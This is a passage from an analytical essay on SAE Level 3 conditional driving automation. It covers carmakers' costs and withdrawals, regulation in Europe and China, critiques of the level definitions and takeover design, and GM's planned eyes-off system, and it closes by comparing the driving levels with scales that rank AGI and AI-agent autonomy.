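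Level 2 also needs hundreds of thousands of customers, but it can reach them because a carmaker can offer it across its range. ABI Research estimates that 30% to 40% of buyers choose Tesla's and General Motors' systems, and expects a higher rate for Mercedes-Benz and BMW. That forecast may be optimistic, since few Western customers can use the Mercedes system yet.

Regulation also favours the cheaper system. A separate UN rule, Regulation 171, covers advanced Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible, so carmakers can introduce them in many countries fairly quickly. S&P Global writes that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have put the newer Level 3 limits of 130 km/h and automated lane changes into national law. The firm expects Level 2+ to become the mainstream option by 2030 and Level 3 to remain a niche.

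John Krafcik, who ran Waymo when it released its videos of napping commuters, told Reuters that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 are finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". He now sits on the board of Rivian, which is expanding its own hands-free Level 2 system, so he has a stake in the alternative. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the parts supplier Bosch, said "We don't know if Level 3 ever makes financial sense". His doubt is more persuasive because it runs against Bosch's interest, since a Level 3 car needs more of the braking and steering parts that Bosch makes.

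### Smith's argument for a limited Level 4

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, thinks money spent on Level 3 would be better spent on Level 4. He told Reuters that keeping a Level 3 car going until its driver responds means "going football fields down a road, minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". At 65 mph, a car travels 174 metres in six seconds, nearly two football fields. A car that can drive that far without help when something has gone wrong already does much of what a Level 4 car must do.

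Smith therefore wants regulators to aim for Level 4 within limited operating conditions, as long as those conditions are broad enough to make the car useful. On a motorway, for example, the owner could sleep. If the car reached its limits, it would leave the traffic and stop somewhere safe by itself, so nobody would have to prove that a distracted person can take over in ten seconds.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 may be smaller than it sounds, because Regulation 157 already requires a Level 3 car to stop by itself if nobody responds. But a Level 4 car must get to safety every time, even if its owner won't wake up at the end of the motorway. Waymo has far more experience with driverless cars than any carmaker, yet its cars drove into motorway roadworks often enough that California banned them from freeways. Smith's condition about usefulness is also hard to meet, since narrow operating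 conditions would make a Level 4 car as unattractive as they made Drive Pilot.

### What the driver's time might be worth

The simplest argument for building Level 3 is that it saves drivers time. "We can start saving them time immediately," Ford's Doug Field told Reuters. A hands-free system that the driver must supervise makes a journey less tiring, but it doesn't free the driver to answer an email. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that Sam Abuelsamid of the research firm Telemetry expects people to be more willing to pay once they get that time back.

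A better system could free up much more time than Drive Pilot did. The hypothetical Los Angeles commuter got about 121 hours a year from Drive Pilot, at $21 per hour. If the system also worked in fast traffic and after dark, it could drive for 33 minutes of each 51-minute trip, or 253 hours a year. At the same subscription price, each hour would cost about $10. This estimate assumes that rain never makes the system unavailable, but it shows how strongly the value depends on operating conditions.

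Carmakers may also need something new to charge for. The Chinese brands Leapmotor and BYD already include advanced Level 2 features in the price of their cars, and Reuters suggests this could lead to a global price war if Western buyers come to expect the same. ABI Research thinks Level 3 could help premium carmakers stand out in China, where many cars now offer similar screens and software. If supervised driving becomes a standard feature, it will bring in less of the revenue that now makes it look better than Level 3.

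The parts and software should also get cheaper. S&P Global expects stronger computers, cheaper sensors and AI systems that learn the whole driving task to make later Level 3 programmes more viable than the first. ABI Research recommends that carmakers build on their Level 2 systems by adding sensors, computing power and detailed maps to replace the driver's supervision in some conditions. Level 3 would then be an upgrade to a system that already covers its costs, so the carmaker would not have to recover the full $1.5 billion from eyes-off customers. One risk of this plan is adding hardware too early, as Volvo did when it installed lidar before it had the software.

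ABI Research also doubts that Level 2 drivers can remain ready to intervene as the systems improve and rarely need help. It suggests that the car could keep drivers involved by describing what it detects and why it is changing course. But a driver who has stopped watching the road may well ignore these explanations too. If so, Level 3 may be the more honest design, because it doesn't treat constant supervision as a safeguard when the driver is no longer providing it.

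Several companies are aiming for 2028 with systems that work at motorway speeds and on more roads, Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder. Ford and General Motors are among them. GM is testing its planned system with hundreds of volunteers in a simulator, where it tracks their eyes, heart rate and stress while they play the phone game Candy Crush to keep them absorbed. This is a reasonably demanding test, given how much handheld devices slow takeovers. GM also wants drivers not to take over when the car is driving well, an issue that earlier takeover experiments largely left out.

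State-by-state approval could still limit what customers get, and Abuelsamid said it "remains to be seen" where GM will be able to offer its system in 2028.

### XPeng against Huawei

Chinese companies disagree over whether to build Level 3. He Xiaopeng, chairman of the carmaker XPeng, said on 2 March 2026 that China should go directly from Level 2 to Level 4. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), he argued that Level 3 is still essentially close to Level 2 because the driver remains mainly responsible, whereas at Level 4 the system is responsible. He also thought that a level between the two would create difficulties for hardware, software and the law. The driving-software company DeepRoute also favours skipping Level 3.

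Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's automotive technology business, took the opposite view on 11 April. He called Level 3 indispensable because it is the point where the system goes from assisting the driver to driving the car, and where the carmaker and its suppliers become responsible for safety while the system is on. But according to Internet Info Agency's account of his speech, he also conceded that Level 3 is only a marginal improvement for users over Level 2, that it often asks the driver to take over, and that nobody has settled who is liable for a crash before the driver has resumed control.

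He Xiaopeng's claim about responsibility is hard to reconcile with Chinese policy. Guidelines published in September 2025 make carmakers liable for accidents that happen while a Level 3 system is active, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026). His argument makes more sense as a complaint that the person still has a duty while the car is driving. The guidelines do not seem to resolve Jin's question about the seconds after a takeover request.

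Zheng Yali of SAE-China, the Chinese society of automotive engineers, sided largely with Huawei in June. She accepted that robotaxis, delivery vehicles, mines and ports could skip Level 3, but she thought mass-produced private cars could not. One of her reasons was that Level 3 cars would collect the data on rare situations that developers need for Level 4. Level 2 cars collect such data too, and there are far more of them. Level 3 cars would add records of how people respond to takeover requests, but a Level 4 system would have no use for them.

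Zheng also argued that Level 3 would give regulators practice in writing rules on safety and liability. But China's new standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 together, so its regulators have not waited for Level 3 to spread. Finally, she argued that Level 3 would get customers used to a car that drives itself. Audi of America's president made the same argument in 2017, but the experience of Google's commuters suggests that people need little help learning to trust a car. Learning when they must take over is harder, and a Level 4 owner would not need that skill.

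Counterpoint Research, a technology market research firm, interprets the new standard as making Level 3 and Level 4 separate businesses rather than successive steps, with Level 3 for private cars and Level 4 for commercial fleets, according to 财闻's *机构：预计L3自动驾驶面向个人市场的开放，还将耗时2至3年* (2026). On this view, XPeng and Huawei could both be right about different vehicles. But XPeng's route would also bring Level 4 to private cars, and Counterpoint's division does not show that this could never work.

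### Chinese permits and Volkswagen's test cars

Private buyers in China still cannot simply order a Level 3 car. On 22 October 2026, Guo Shougang, an official at the industry ministry, said a second round of access pilots was under way, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). This round followed the permits given to Changan and BAIC in December 2025. By then, automated test vehicles in China had covered more than 220 million kilometres, though that total is not limited to Level 3.

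The ministry published the mandatory safety standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new models from 1 July 2027. ABI Research expects eyes-off motorway systems to take off in China from 2027. Counterpoint is more cautious. It expects conditional permits to lead to small batches and then large-scale sales, with the private market opening in another two to three years, which would mean between mid-2028 and mid-2029. S&P Global says China bars hands-free driving even at Level 3. If that rule stays in force, drivers could look away but could not comfortably use a laptop, which would remove part of what they are paying for.

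Volkswagen is aiming for the earlier date and plans to put Level 3 in Chinese customers' cars in the second half of 2027, starting with the ID. Unyx 06 and 07, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. In October 2026 it announced a permit to test Level 3 and collect driving data on public roads in Hefei. The permit does not allow sales, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. Volkswagen did not say which authority issued the permit, how many cars it covers or which roads they may use.

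Volkswagen is taking a different technical approach from Honda's in 2021. Its unit CARIZON is developing a single AI model that turns raw sensor data into driving decisions, according to CARIAD's *Volkswagen Group China Accelerates L3 and L4 Development* (2026). Volkswagen says it simulates the equivalent of 5 million kilometres of safety testing a day, nearly four times the distance Honda drove on real expressways before its launch. Simulated kilometres are worth less than real ones, particularly for situations the simulation's designers did not think of, but they let engineers test changes far more often.

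William Li (Li Bin), who runs the carmaker NIO, said at the same October conference as Guo that driving systems must pass two tests. Users must be willing to pay for them, and insurers or other outsiders must show from accident data that the car is safer than a human driver. No Level 3 system has publicly passed either test.

### How much was the first generation to blame?

Most of the commercial failure so far seems to come from the limits of the first systems. Honda and BMW sold Level 3 only for slow traffic, as did Mercedes-Benz until the last year it offered it. Customers turned down an expensive feature they could seldom use, but their refusal is little evidence of whether they would pay for one that worked throughout a motorway journey. The nearest test was Mercedes-Benz's 95 km/h version in Germany, which the company withdrew after about a year. But that version did not work at night,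 and its limited sales to luxury-car owners are weak evidence about demand at lower prices.

The failures at Hyundai and Kia are harder to blame on a narrow product, since both companies stopped before customers could refuse it. The group evidently could not make a car drive unsupervised at 80 km/h in 2023. Better software may solve that problem, but carmakers kept only two of the six dated launch promises in the table, Honda's and BMW's, and both were for traffic jams. The plans for 2027 and 2028 are more ambitious, so some will probably slip.

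Other drawbacks are inherent to Level 3. The carmaker must pay for backup systems and accept more liability, while the customer has to stay awake and within reach of the wheel. Cheaper parts can reduce the cost of the backup systems, but Level 3's value will remain limited because customers can never sleep through an overnight drive to another city.

Commercial use has not yet fairly tested the handover problem. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) concludes that BMW "managed rather than solved" it, and a 60 km/h limit did much to make it manageable. Faster Level 3 systems give up that protection, so their success may depend mainly on how far they can stop relying on the driver in an emergency.

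## Does the trouble lie in how the levels were defined?

The definition is partly to blame. Under SAE's standard, a Level 3 system may switch itself off even if nobody has answered its takeover request, and numbering the levels 0 to 5 makes it look as if carmakers should work through them in order. Regulators have dealt with much of the safety problem by requiring the car to stop by itself if nobody takes over. The numbering still causes confusion, and General Motors now rejects the Level 3 label for an eyes-off system that trade reporters call Level 3.

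### When nobody answers the request

In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) argue against the definition in the 2016 edition of J3016. Under that definition, the car asks the person to take over and switches itself off "an appropriate time" later. The person may miss the request, misread the scene or freeze, and if the car switches off anyway, nobody is driving.

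They asked which kind of takeover request would work best, given that some people will fail to respond. They took the options from a ten-point scale, published by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that describes how much say a computer leaves to its operator. Most of the scale doesn't apply to takeover requests. At the low end, the computer offers several choices, or advice that the person can disregard, whereas a car that needs its driver has only one option to present. At the high end, the computer acts without telling the person beforehand. That leaves three designs to compare with SAE's own.

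Inagaki and Sheridan compared the designs by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over, *a* the benefit when they do, *b* the benefit when the car gets itself to safety, and *c* the harm when nobody controls the car. SAE's design has an expected utility of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. A car that keeps driving until the person has taken over has an expected utility of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The second is higher by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so that design is better whenever the person might not take over, provided that the car's own attempt to reach safety is better than leaving it uncontrolled.

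The scores below use invented numbers. Of every 100 people, 95 take over, two would refuse if they could, and three do nothing. A good takeover scores 1, the car's own stop scores 0.8, and an uncontrolled car scores −100. For the most urgent request, 70 people take over, and each rushed takeover scores 0.5.

| Design of the request | What happens without a takeover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take over within a set time (SAE, 2016) | The car switches off | −4.05 |
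| Take over within a set time; the car switches off only once the person is driving | The car heads for a minimal risk condition | 0.99 |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | After a refusal, the car heads for a minimal risk condition; after silence, it switches off | −2.03 |
| Take over now | The car switches off almost at once | −29.65 |

The ranking does not depend on these particular numbers, but it does depend on Inagaki and Sheridan's assumption that drivers are equally likely to respond in the first three designs, because they get the same information and the same time. Drivers who know that the car will stop by itself might be less likely to respond. That would matter little if the stop were safe. If it were dangerous, say a halt in a fast lane valued at −10 instead of 0.8, the design that keeps driving would still rank first unless the share of drivers who took over in that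 design fell from 95% to below about 70%.

They also examined whether the car should slow down during a takeover request, as the UN rule allows. Slowing improves SAE's design because it gives the person more time and may reduce panic. In the design where the car keeps driving, slowing helps only if people handle the situation better than the car does. If the car is better, slowing can do harm by encouraging a worse driver to take over.

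When some aircraft lose cabin pressure, they already warn the crew, start a countdown, and descend automatically if the crew neither cancels the warning nor acts. Inagaki and Sheridan contrast this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots were professionals, unlike most drivers. One crash cannot show how often such handovers fail, but the utility argument doesn't depend on a high failure rate.

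### A car without a level

The best design in this comparison does not fit Level 3 as SAE defined it in 2016, because at Level 3 the person performs the fallback. It doesn't fit Level 4 either, because a Level 4 system cannot rely on anyone to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the scale was missing a level.

In SAE's 2014 edition, a Level 4 ("High Automation") car would alert the driver several seconds before they had to take over, and could reach a minimal risk condition by itself if they failed to respond. In 2016 SAE rewrote Level 4 so that it no longer involved a driver who was expected to take over. SAE presented the 2016 edition as keeping the functional distinctions of 2014, but this change moved the boundary of Level 4.

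Inagaki and Sheridan proposed that SAE either put the 2014 version of High Automation back between Levels 3 and 4 or change Level 3 so that the car performs the fallback whenever the driver doesn't. Inagaki drafted wording for the revised Level 3 in a Japanese text, 稲垣 (2018), *SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義の不備を解消するには*. Under his wording, the system does all the driving within its operating conditions and, when it cannot continue, asks the driver to take over, leaving ample time to do so. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

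They also suggested making the handover gradual. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel, and the car's share shrinks as the driver's grows. This might help a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the road, but not one who is asleep.

The 2021 edition resolves the naming problem without adding a level, because it allows some Level 3 cars to be able to stop by themselves. The car that Inagaki and Sheridan could not classify is therefore Level 3, unless it can reach safety every time.

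The safety objection stands, because SAE permits a Level 3 car to stop itself when the driver fails to take over but doesn't require it to. A manufacturer could build a car whose automation switches off while the driver is asleep and still correctly call it Level 3. SAE can fairly reply that J3016 is a classification, not a safety standard, and has to cover bad designs as well as good ones. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether a car is safe, though buyers are likely to use it as one.

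### When a Level 3 car can always reach safety

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reached a similar view from the 2021 edition. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (Koopman, 2021), he argues that a car which does only the minimum for Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. He is particularly worried that the person must react to an "evident" vehicle failure even without a takeover request. An ordinary driver may not recognise a failure that is evident to an engineer, and Koopman has seen people keep driving with a flat tyre or a smoking car. Even someone who feels a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic will probably hit another vehicle before regaining control.

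Koopman describes three ways to make a Level 3 car safer. The manufacturer can monitor the driver well enough to be sure they can respond. It can restrict the car to places where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and make sure the car detects every failure relevant to driving and can always make at least that stop. Or it can guarantee that the car reaches a minimal risk condition whatever goes wrong, but then the car is by definition capable of Level 4, even if the manufacturer would prefer the driver to take over.

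UN Regulation 157 seems to push every approved Level 3 car into that last group, since the car must stop by itself when the driver ignores a request. Whether a car belongs there depends on what the manufacturer calls the stop. SAE accepts that a halt in the lane can be a minimal risk condition. But the car can remain at Level 3 if the manufacturer reserves that term for a stop on the hard shoulder and calls a halt in the lane a "failure mitigation strategy", which SAE treats separately. Koopman regards this as hair-splitting, and the two descriptions could indeed apply to cars that behave identically in a traffic jam.

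Levels 3 and 4 still differ, because the maker of a Level 3 car can rely on the driver to handle faults that the system does not monitor, and the maker of a Level 4 car cannot. In practice the difference narrows above 60 km/h, because a car approved for higher speeds must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop. Koopman, writing when the limit was 60 km/h, thought stopping in the lane might be tolerable in a slow traffic jam.

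Regulators now approve a Level 3 system only if it meets much of the revised definition that Inagaki and Sheridan wanted. SAE's definition cannot explain why Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their systems, because both already did more than it required.

Level 4 does not guarantee a useful car either. Koopman points out that a car could qualify even if it pulled over every kilometre and waited for its driver to get it moving again, and so could a robotaxi that never fails within its service area.

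### Numbers that look like steps

Other critics object to the numbering itself. Two social researchers who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars argued that the levels encourage people to believe that automation advances in a straight line, that it replaces human work, and that more of it is better. In their view, the scale gives governments poor guidance because it points towards more automation without showing whether that is desirable. It also draws attention to software and sensors and away from the roads, mapping and traffic rules that help a system work.

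A Waymo minivan on public roads in Arizona and a slow shuttle on a segregated track at Heathrow Airport were both "Level 4", although they had little in common. The level number leaves out the operating conditions, which determine what each vehicle is useful for. Likewise, buyers could not tell from "Level 3" whether Drive Pilot worked in rain or darkness, or that it needed a car in front.

They argued less convincingly that a prototype with a backup driver is at most Level 3 in practice, whatever its developer calls it. But under J3016 the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a robotaxi prototype does not change level when an employee sits at the wheel. Still, they were right that the label can mislead the public, who may take "Level 4 testing" to mean that the car no longer needs a driver.

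The concern is older than the SAE scale. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that people wrongly read levels of autonomy as "scaffolds of increasing difficulty". Earlier researchers had numbered degrees of automation to list ways of dividing work between people and machines, without assuming that the highest number was best. Sheridan, who helped start the practice, later wrote of "the difficulty, even impossibility" of turning such scales into useful design tools.

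SAE's defence is that the levels sort roles and are not a ranking. In the 2018 edition it described them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names, like those on football shirts, and do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. On this reading, going straight to Level 4 without building Level 3 is an ordinary product decision.

The defence is correct about what J3016 commits a manufacturer to, but SAE made the misreading easy. It numbered the levels by how much of the work the car does, so they do form a sequence of a kind, and its task force had described them as providing "a step-wise progression". A reader who sees 2, 3 and 4 will naturally assume that 3 follows 2 and is easier than 4. Names such as "supervised", "standby" and "driverless" would have suggested this less, though engineers would have lost a convenient shorthand.

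Carmakers and governments use the J3016 scale unevenly. S&P Global writes that the Chinese industry has emphasized it much less since 2020, after regulators accepted Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot on motorways in 2019. Chinese companies came to treat that kind of supervised system as their flagship product. But Chinese regulators have written Levels 3 and 4 into their new mandatory standard, so the distinction now matters more in law.

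### Driving or riding

Researchers at MIT's AgeLab and staff of the American magazine Consumer Reports proposed replacing the six levels with two words for the public. In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), a person is "driving" if the system needs them to stay engaged in any part of the task, and "riding" if it doesn't.

The proposal drew partly on surveys that 292 people completed in July 2018. Some respondents saw SAE's names and definitions, while others saw one of three alternative sets written in plainer language, with terms such as "supervised driving" and "driverless". The plainer terms had only mixed benefits. With both kinds of wording, people were best at telling apart the extremes and had more trouble with the types in between.

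The respondents came through notices on research centres' websites, so they probably knew more about cars and technology than most buyers, and the public may well be more confused. But the surveys tested lists of several types, not the two-word split, which the researchers proposed in response to the results. People who can tell a driverless car from an ordinary one may not know which of the two words applies to a car that lets them read but might need them to take over.

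Their stronger argument is about attention. SAE treats watching the road and being ready to respond as separate duties, so the car can take over the first while the person keeps the second. Seppelt and colleagues think that both are forms of monitoring, and that people do both well only while they are involved in controlling the car. If so, a person who has stopped watching is also less ready to respond, even though SAE still gives them that duty. Drivers' slow recovery of steering and traffic awareness in the takeover experiments supports this. The drivers in Pipkorn's study who avoided the hazard after a timely warning are evidence against it, at least for short drives.

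The AgeLab team's alternative lists had no obvious place for a privately owned Level 3 car. The team put a "self-driving test vehicle" that needs professional supervision in the place of SAE's conditional automation. A consumer scheme with two words would class the owner of a Drive Pilot car as "driving", which is correct in that the owner has duties but omits that the owner is allowed to look away.

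Carmakers in the American market wanted the main line drawn between Levels 2 and 3 instead. In March 2022 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to the chair of SAE's automated-driving task force. It was worried about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat has to do. It praised SAE's updated graphic, which separates driver support from automated driving, and asked to discuss further explanations or changes to J3016.

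So the carmakers would group Level 3 with robotaxis, because the car watches the road in both, while the AgeLab team would group it with driver assistance, because the person still has a role in driving. Both groupings have an accurate basis. A two-way split is easy to remember, but it has to misdescribe either the driver's freedom to look away or the duty to take over again.

Several other schemes avoid the problem by classifying something else. Railways have four "grades of automation", which work fairly well because engineers can close a line to other traffic. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987. The European project INFRAMIX proposed levels for roads, based on the digital support they give automated cars. Koopman designed his "vehicle automation modes" to be compatible with SAE's levels while concentrating on what makes a car suitable for its driver.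 None of these schemes removes the need to tell Level 3 owners, in plain words, that they may look away and must take over when the car signals.

### General Motors rejects the label

The argument over names now applies to a product that GM plans to sell. GM closed Cruise, its $10 billion robotaxi division, in December 2024, according to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026). In October 2025, it announced that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, starting on highways (GM, 2025). Turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show when the driver can read or catch up on messages.

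GM plans to combine lidar, radar and cameras with technology from Cruise, including AI models trained on five million driverless miles. It also cites Super Cruise, its Level 2 system, which had covered 700 million hands-free miles by then without a reported crash attributed to the system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Super Cruise drivers must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

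Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and co-founded the self-driving lorry company Aurora. At a company event in New York on 21 October 2026, he said GM would extend the system to its large petrol pickups and SUVs, which far outsell the Escalade IQ. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that he gave no date. Anderson also described a later "Mission Mode", in which the car would collect groceries or drop off laundry with nobody inside.

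"We are not developing L3 autonomy," Anderson said at the event, in a remark that Walford quotes from The Drive. He thinks Level 3 is a convenient label that makes SAE's levels look like a continuous range. He sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that do not, and says GM intends to skip it by building a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

Engineers at other companies have also doubted that driver assistance can develop smoothly into Level 4. Specialists told WardsAuto that most companies develop the two in parallel, with separate teams. One of them, Vijayan, said the human is the best sensor in a Level 2 car, so removing the human is a big jump.

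The standard nevertheless already includes Anderson's gap, as the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. His complaint makes sense as a criticism of presentation, since evenly spaced numbers don't show that one step is much larger than another. He also had a commercial reason to avoid the label. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had just dropped their Level 3 systems, and Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says some executives think passing control back and forth raises safety and liability problems and may not interest enough buyers.

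### Would GM's car still be Level 3?

Reporters have not followed Anderson's lead. *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (Chilton, 2026), published on the day of the event, still calls the system Level 3. Anderson's words do not settle the matter, because a Level 3 car also works "without continuous supervision". Under J3016, the level depends on whether GM designs the car to reach a minimal risk condition every time, including when the person never responds.

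Some of what GM has disclosed fits either Level 3 or Level 4. Its test vehicles have backup steering, braking and electrical power, but so did Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. GM also uses a simulator to measure how many seconds people need to take full control, and one of its managers told St. John and Householder that the alert should come "far enough ahead that you can take over if needed". A Level 4 car could give the same alert at the end of a motorway without relying on the driver to respond.

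The motorway exit is probably the best test of whether GM's feature is Level 3 or Level 4. TTNews' *GM Plans Autonomous SUV for 2028* reports that the feature will disengage on local roads, and Driven Car Guide's *GM announces 'eyes-off' driving system to debut in 2028 Escalade IQ* adds that a human will still have to intervene for off-ramps. If the car can always pull onto a shoulder or into some other safe place as the exit approaches, even with the owner asleep, and doesn't rely on the owner in any other failure, GM can call it Level 4. If it can pull over safely at most exits but not all, it is Level 3, since SAE does not allow a "partial" Level 4.

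GM has not said what its car will do in that case. Its executives talk about reading, watching films and taking meetings, but not about sleeping, which would be the obvious selling point of a car that never needed its driver. They may just be cautious two years before launch. But until GM explains what happens if the driver doesn't respond, "Level 3" is at least as good a description as any other, and Anderson, in rejecting it, is describing what GM hopes to build.

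In September 2026 GM described a "domain-by-domain rollout" in which it tests each set of operating conditions before adding the next. *GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once* (Feder, 2026) gives the order as highways, then more roads, and eventually errands without anyone on board. According to Popa, Anderson told Business Insider that GM's private cars and robotaxis would ultimately "converge". An empty car has no fallback-ready user in the seat, so Mission Mode would have to be Level 4 unless GM used remote drivers, whom SAE would count as the fallback.

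### The order in which the levels arrived

Level 4 cars reached the public before Level 3 ones, so the level numbers don't describe a sequence of products. Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, five months before Honda leased out its first Level 3 Legend.

| Level | Early arrival among customers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | GM's Super Cruise, hands-free, from 2017 | More than 20 GM models; over 1.2 billion hands-free miles |
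| 3 | Honda Legend, March 2021 | No eyes-off passenger cars in production; pilots in China |
| 4 | Waymo's driverless taxis, October 2020 | Waymo service in 15 US metropolitan areas |
| 5 | None | None |

Waymo's recall in November 2026 covered more than 4,400 vehicles. The only published counts of Level 3 cars are Honda's 100 leases and the 114 American cars on the Mercedes-Benz update list, so Waymo's fleet is about 20 times as large as the documented Level 3 fleet of 214. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have not published figures for Germany, where they would have had to sell nearly 4,200 equipped cars for the Level 3 total to match Waymo's fleet. That seems unlikely, given reports that few customers paid for the option. The difference in distance driven is almost certainly far larger than 20 to one, because a taxi drives for much of the day, while a Level 3 system might run for 20 minutes of a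 commute.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Level 3, because Waymo runs its own fleet and can choose where the cars go, maintain them, and send help when one gets stuck. Among cars that private owners can buy, the levels have so far appeared in numerical order. Level 2 came first, then a little Level 3, and nobody yet sells private owners a Level 4 car for public roads. St. John and Householder report that even eyes-off cars have gone out of production. The order of SAE's levels has therefore matched the order of arrival fairly well among privately owned cars, but badly when company-run fleets are included.

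Level 5, the top of the scale, is also empty. In 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said he was not sure that the industry would ever reach it, because self-driving would always have some constraint. A company that worked through the levels in order would therefore pass through Level 3, which Waymo had already decided to skip, on the way to a level that Krafcik thought might never be reached.

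## What does Level 3 show about scales that rank AI systems?

AI researchers have borrowed numbered levels from driving to rank progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They also use levels to describe AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The history of Level 3 suggests how such scales can mislead. People may fail at their part of the job at a given level even when the machine works well. Higher levels can also arrive before lower ones, and a level can be defined years before many people use it.

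### What the AI scales take from driving

Google DeepMind researchers modelled the best-known AGI scale on the driving levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that SAE's levels let people clearly discuss policy and progress on automated vehicles, and that AGI needs something similar.

Morris and colleagues made two scales. Their performance scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Level 2 ("Competent") system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, a Level 3 ("Expert") system reaches the 90th percentile, a Level 4 ("Virtuoso") system reaches the 99th, and a Level 5 system outperforms everybody. They rate narrow systems separately from general ones, which must reach the standard on most of a wide range of tasks. In 2023 they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of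 proteins, at Level 5 among narrow systems and ChatGPT at Level 1 among general ones.

The autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI system share the work, from "AI as a Tool" at Level 1 to "AI as an Agent" at Level 5. Better performance makes the higher autonomy levels possible, but designers can choose a lower one. The researchers note that even when Level 5 cars are widely available, someone learning to drive may still want a Level 0 car. Rating performance and autonomy separately avoids the common misreading of SAE's levels that a higher number means a better car.

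*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, argues that the DeepMind performance scale needs more detail on how percentiles relate to levels and lacks a fixed procedure for revisions. Morris and colleagues revised the scale in September 2025, renaming Level 4 "Exceptional". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the DeepMind scale treats a system as either narrow or general.

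*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels directly for AI agents. It ranks autonomy from A.0 to A.5 and separately ranks an agent's impact, the complexity of its goals and its generality. But its autonomy scale blurs the boundary between SAE's Levels 3 and 4, which matters most in driving. An A.4 agent performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and a person keeps oversight outside them. SAE's Level 4 requires the car to reach safety without help, but A.4 has no equivalent requirement for agents. A.4 therefore has about as much in common with SAE's Level 3 as with its Level 4.

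*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE's scheme to company software. It replaces a car's operating conditions with the limits within which a policy is valid, and the minimal risk condition with rolling back to a stable state. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) matches its levels of AI coding to SAE's one by one.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang build on the DeepMind work but do not mention the SAE levels. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In their view, a developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has and can require even a very capable one to consult its user before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can serve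 as a basis for regulation.

Bloomberg made OpenAI's five stages public in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Bloomberg's story, as reprinted by The Edge Singapore, compared DeepMind's rankings, not OpenAI's, to the driving levels. Fortune (2024) noted that the stages do not include the term AGI, although OpenAI meant them to track progress towards it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, objected that the upper stages describe superintelligence, not human-level AI.

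The same number therefore means very different things.

| Scale | What Level 3 means | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, driving | The car drives under set conditions | Take over when asked |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | The system matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Person and AI collaborate as equals | Share the goals and the tasks |
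| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent does most tasks independently | Give input on critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and acts | Give expertise and preferences when consulted |
| OpenAI | The system can take actions | Not specified |

### When the person is part of the level

Level 3 depends on a person being ready to drive, so a poor response from that person can make it unsafe even if the car does everything its designers promised. AI scales that define levels by the user's role have the same problem, but the performance scale does not, because it ranks only the machine.

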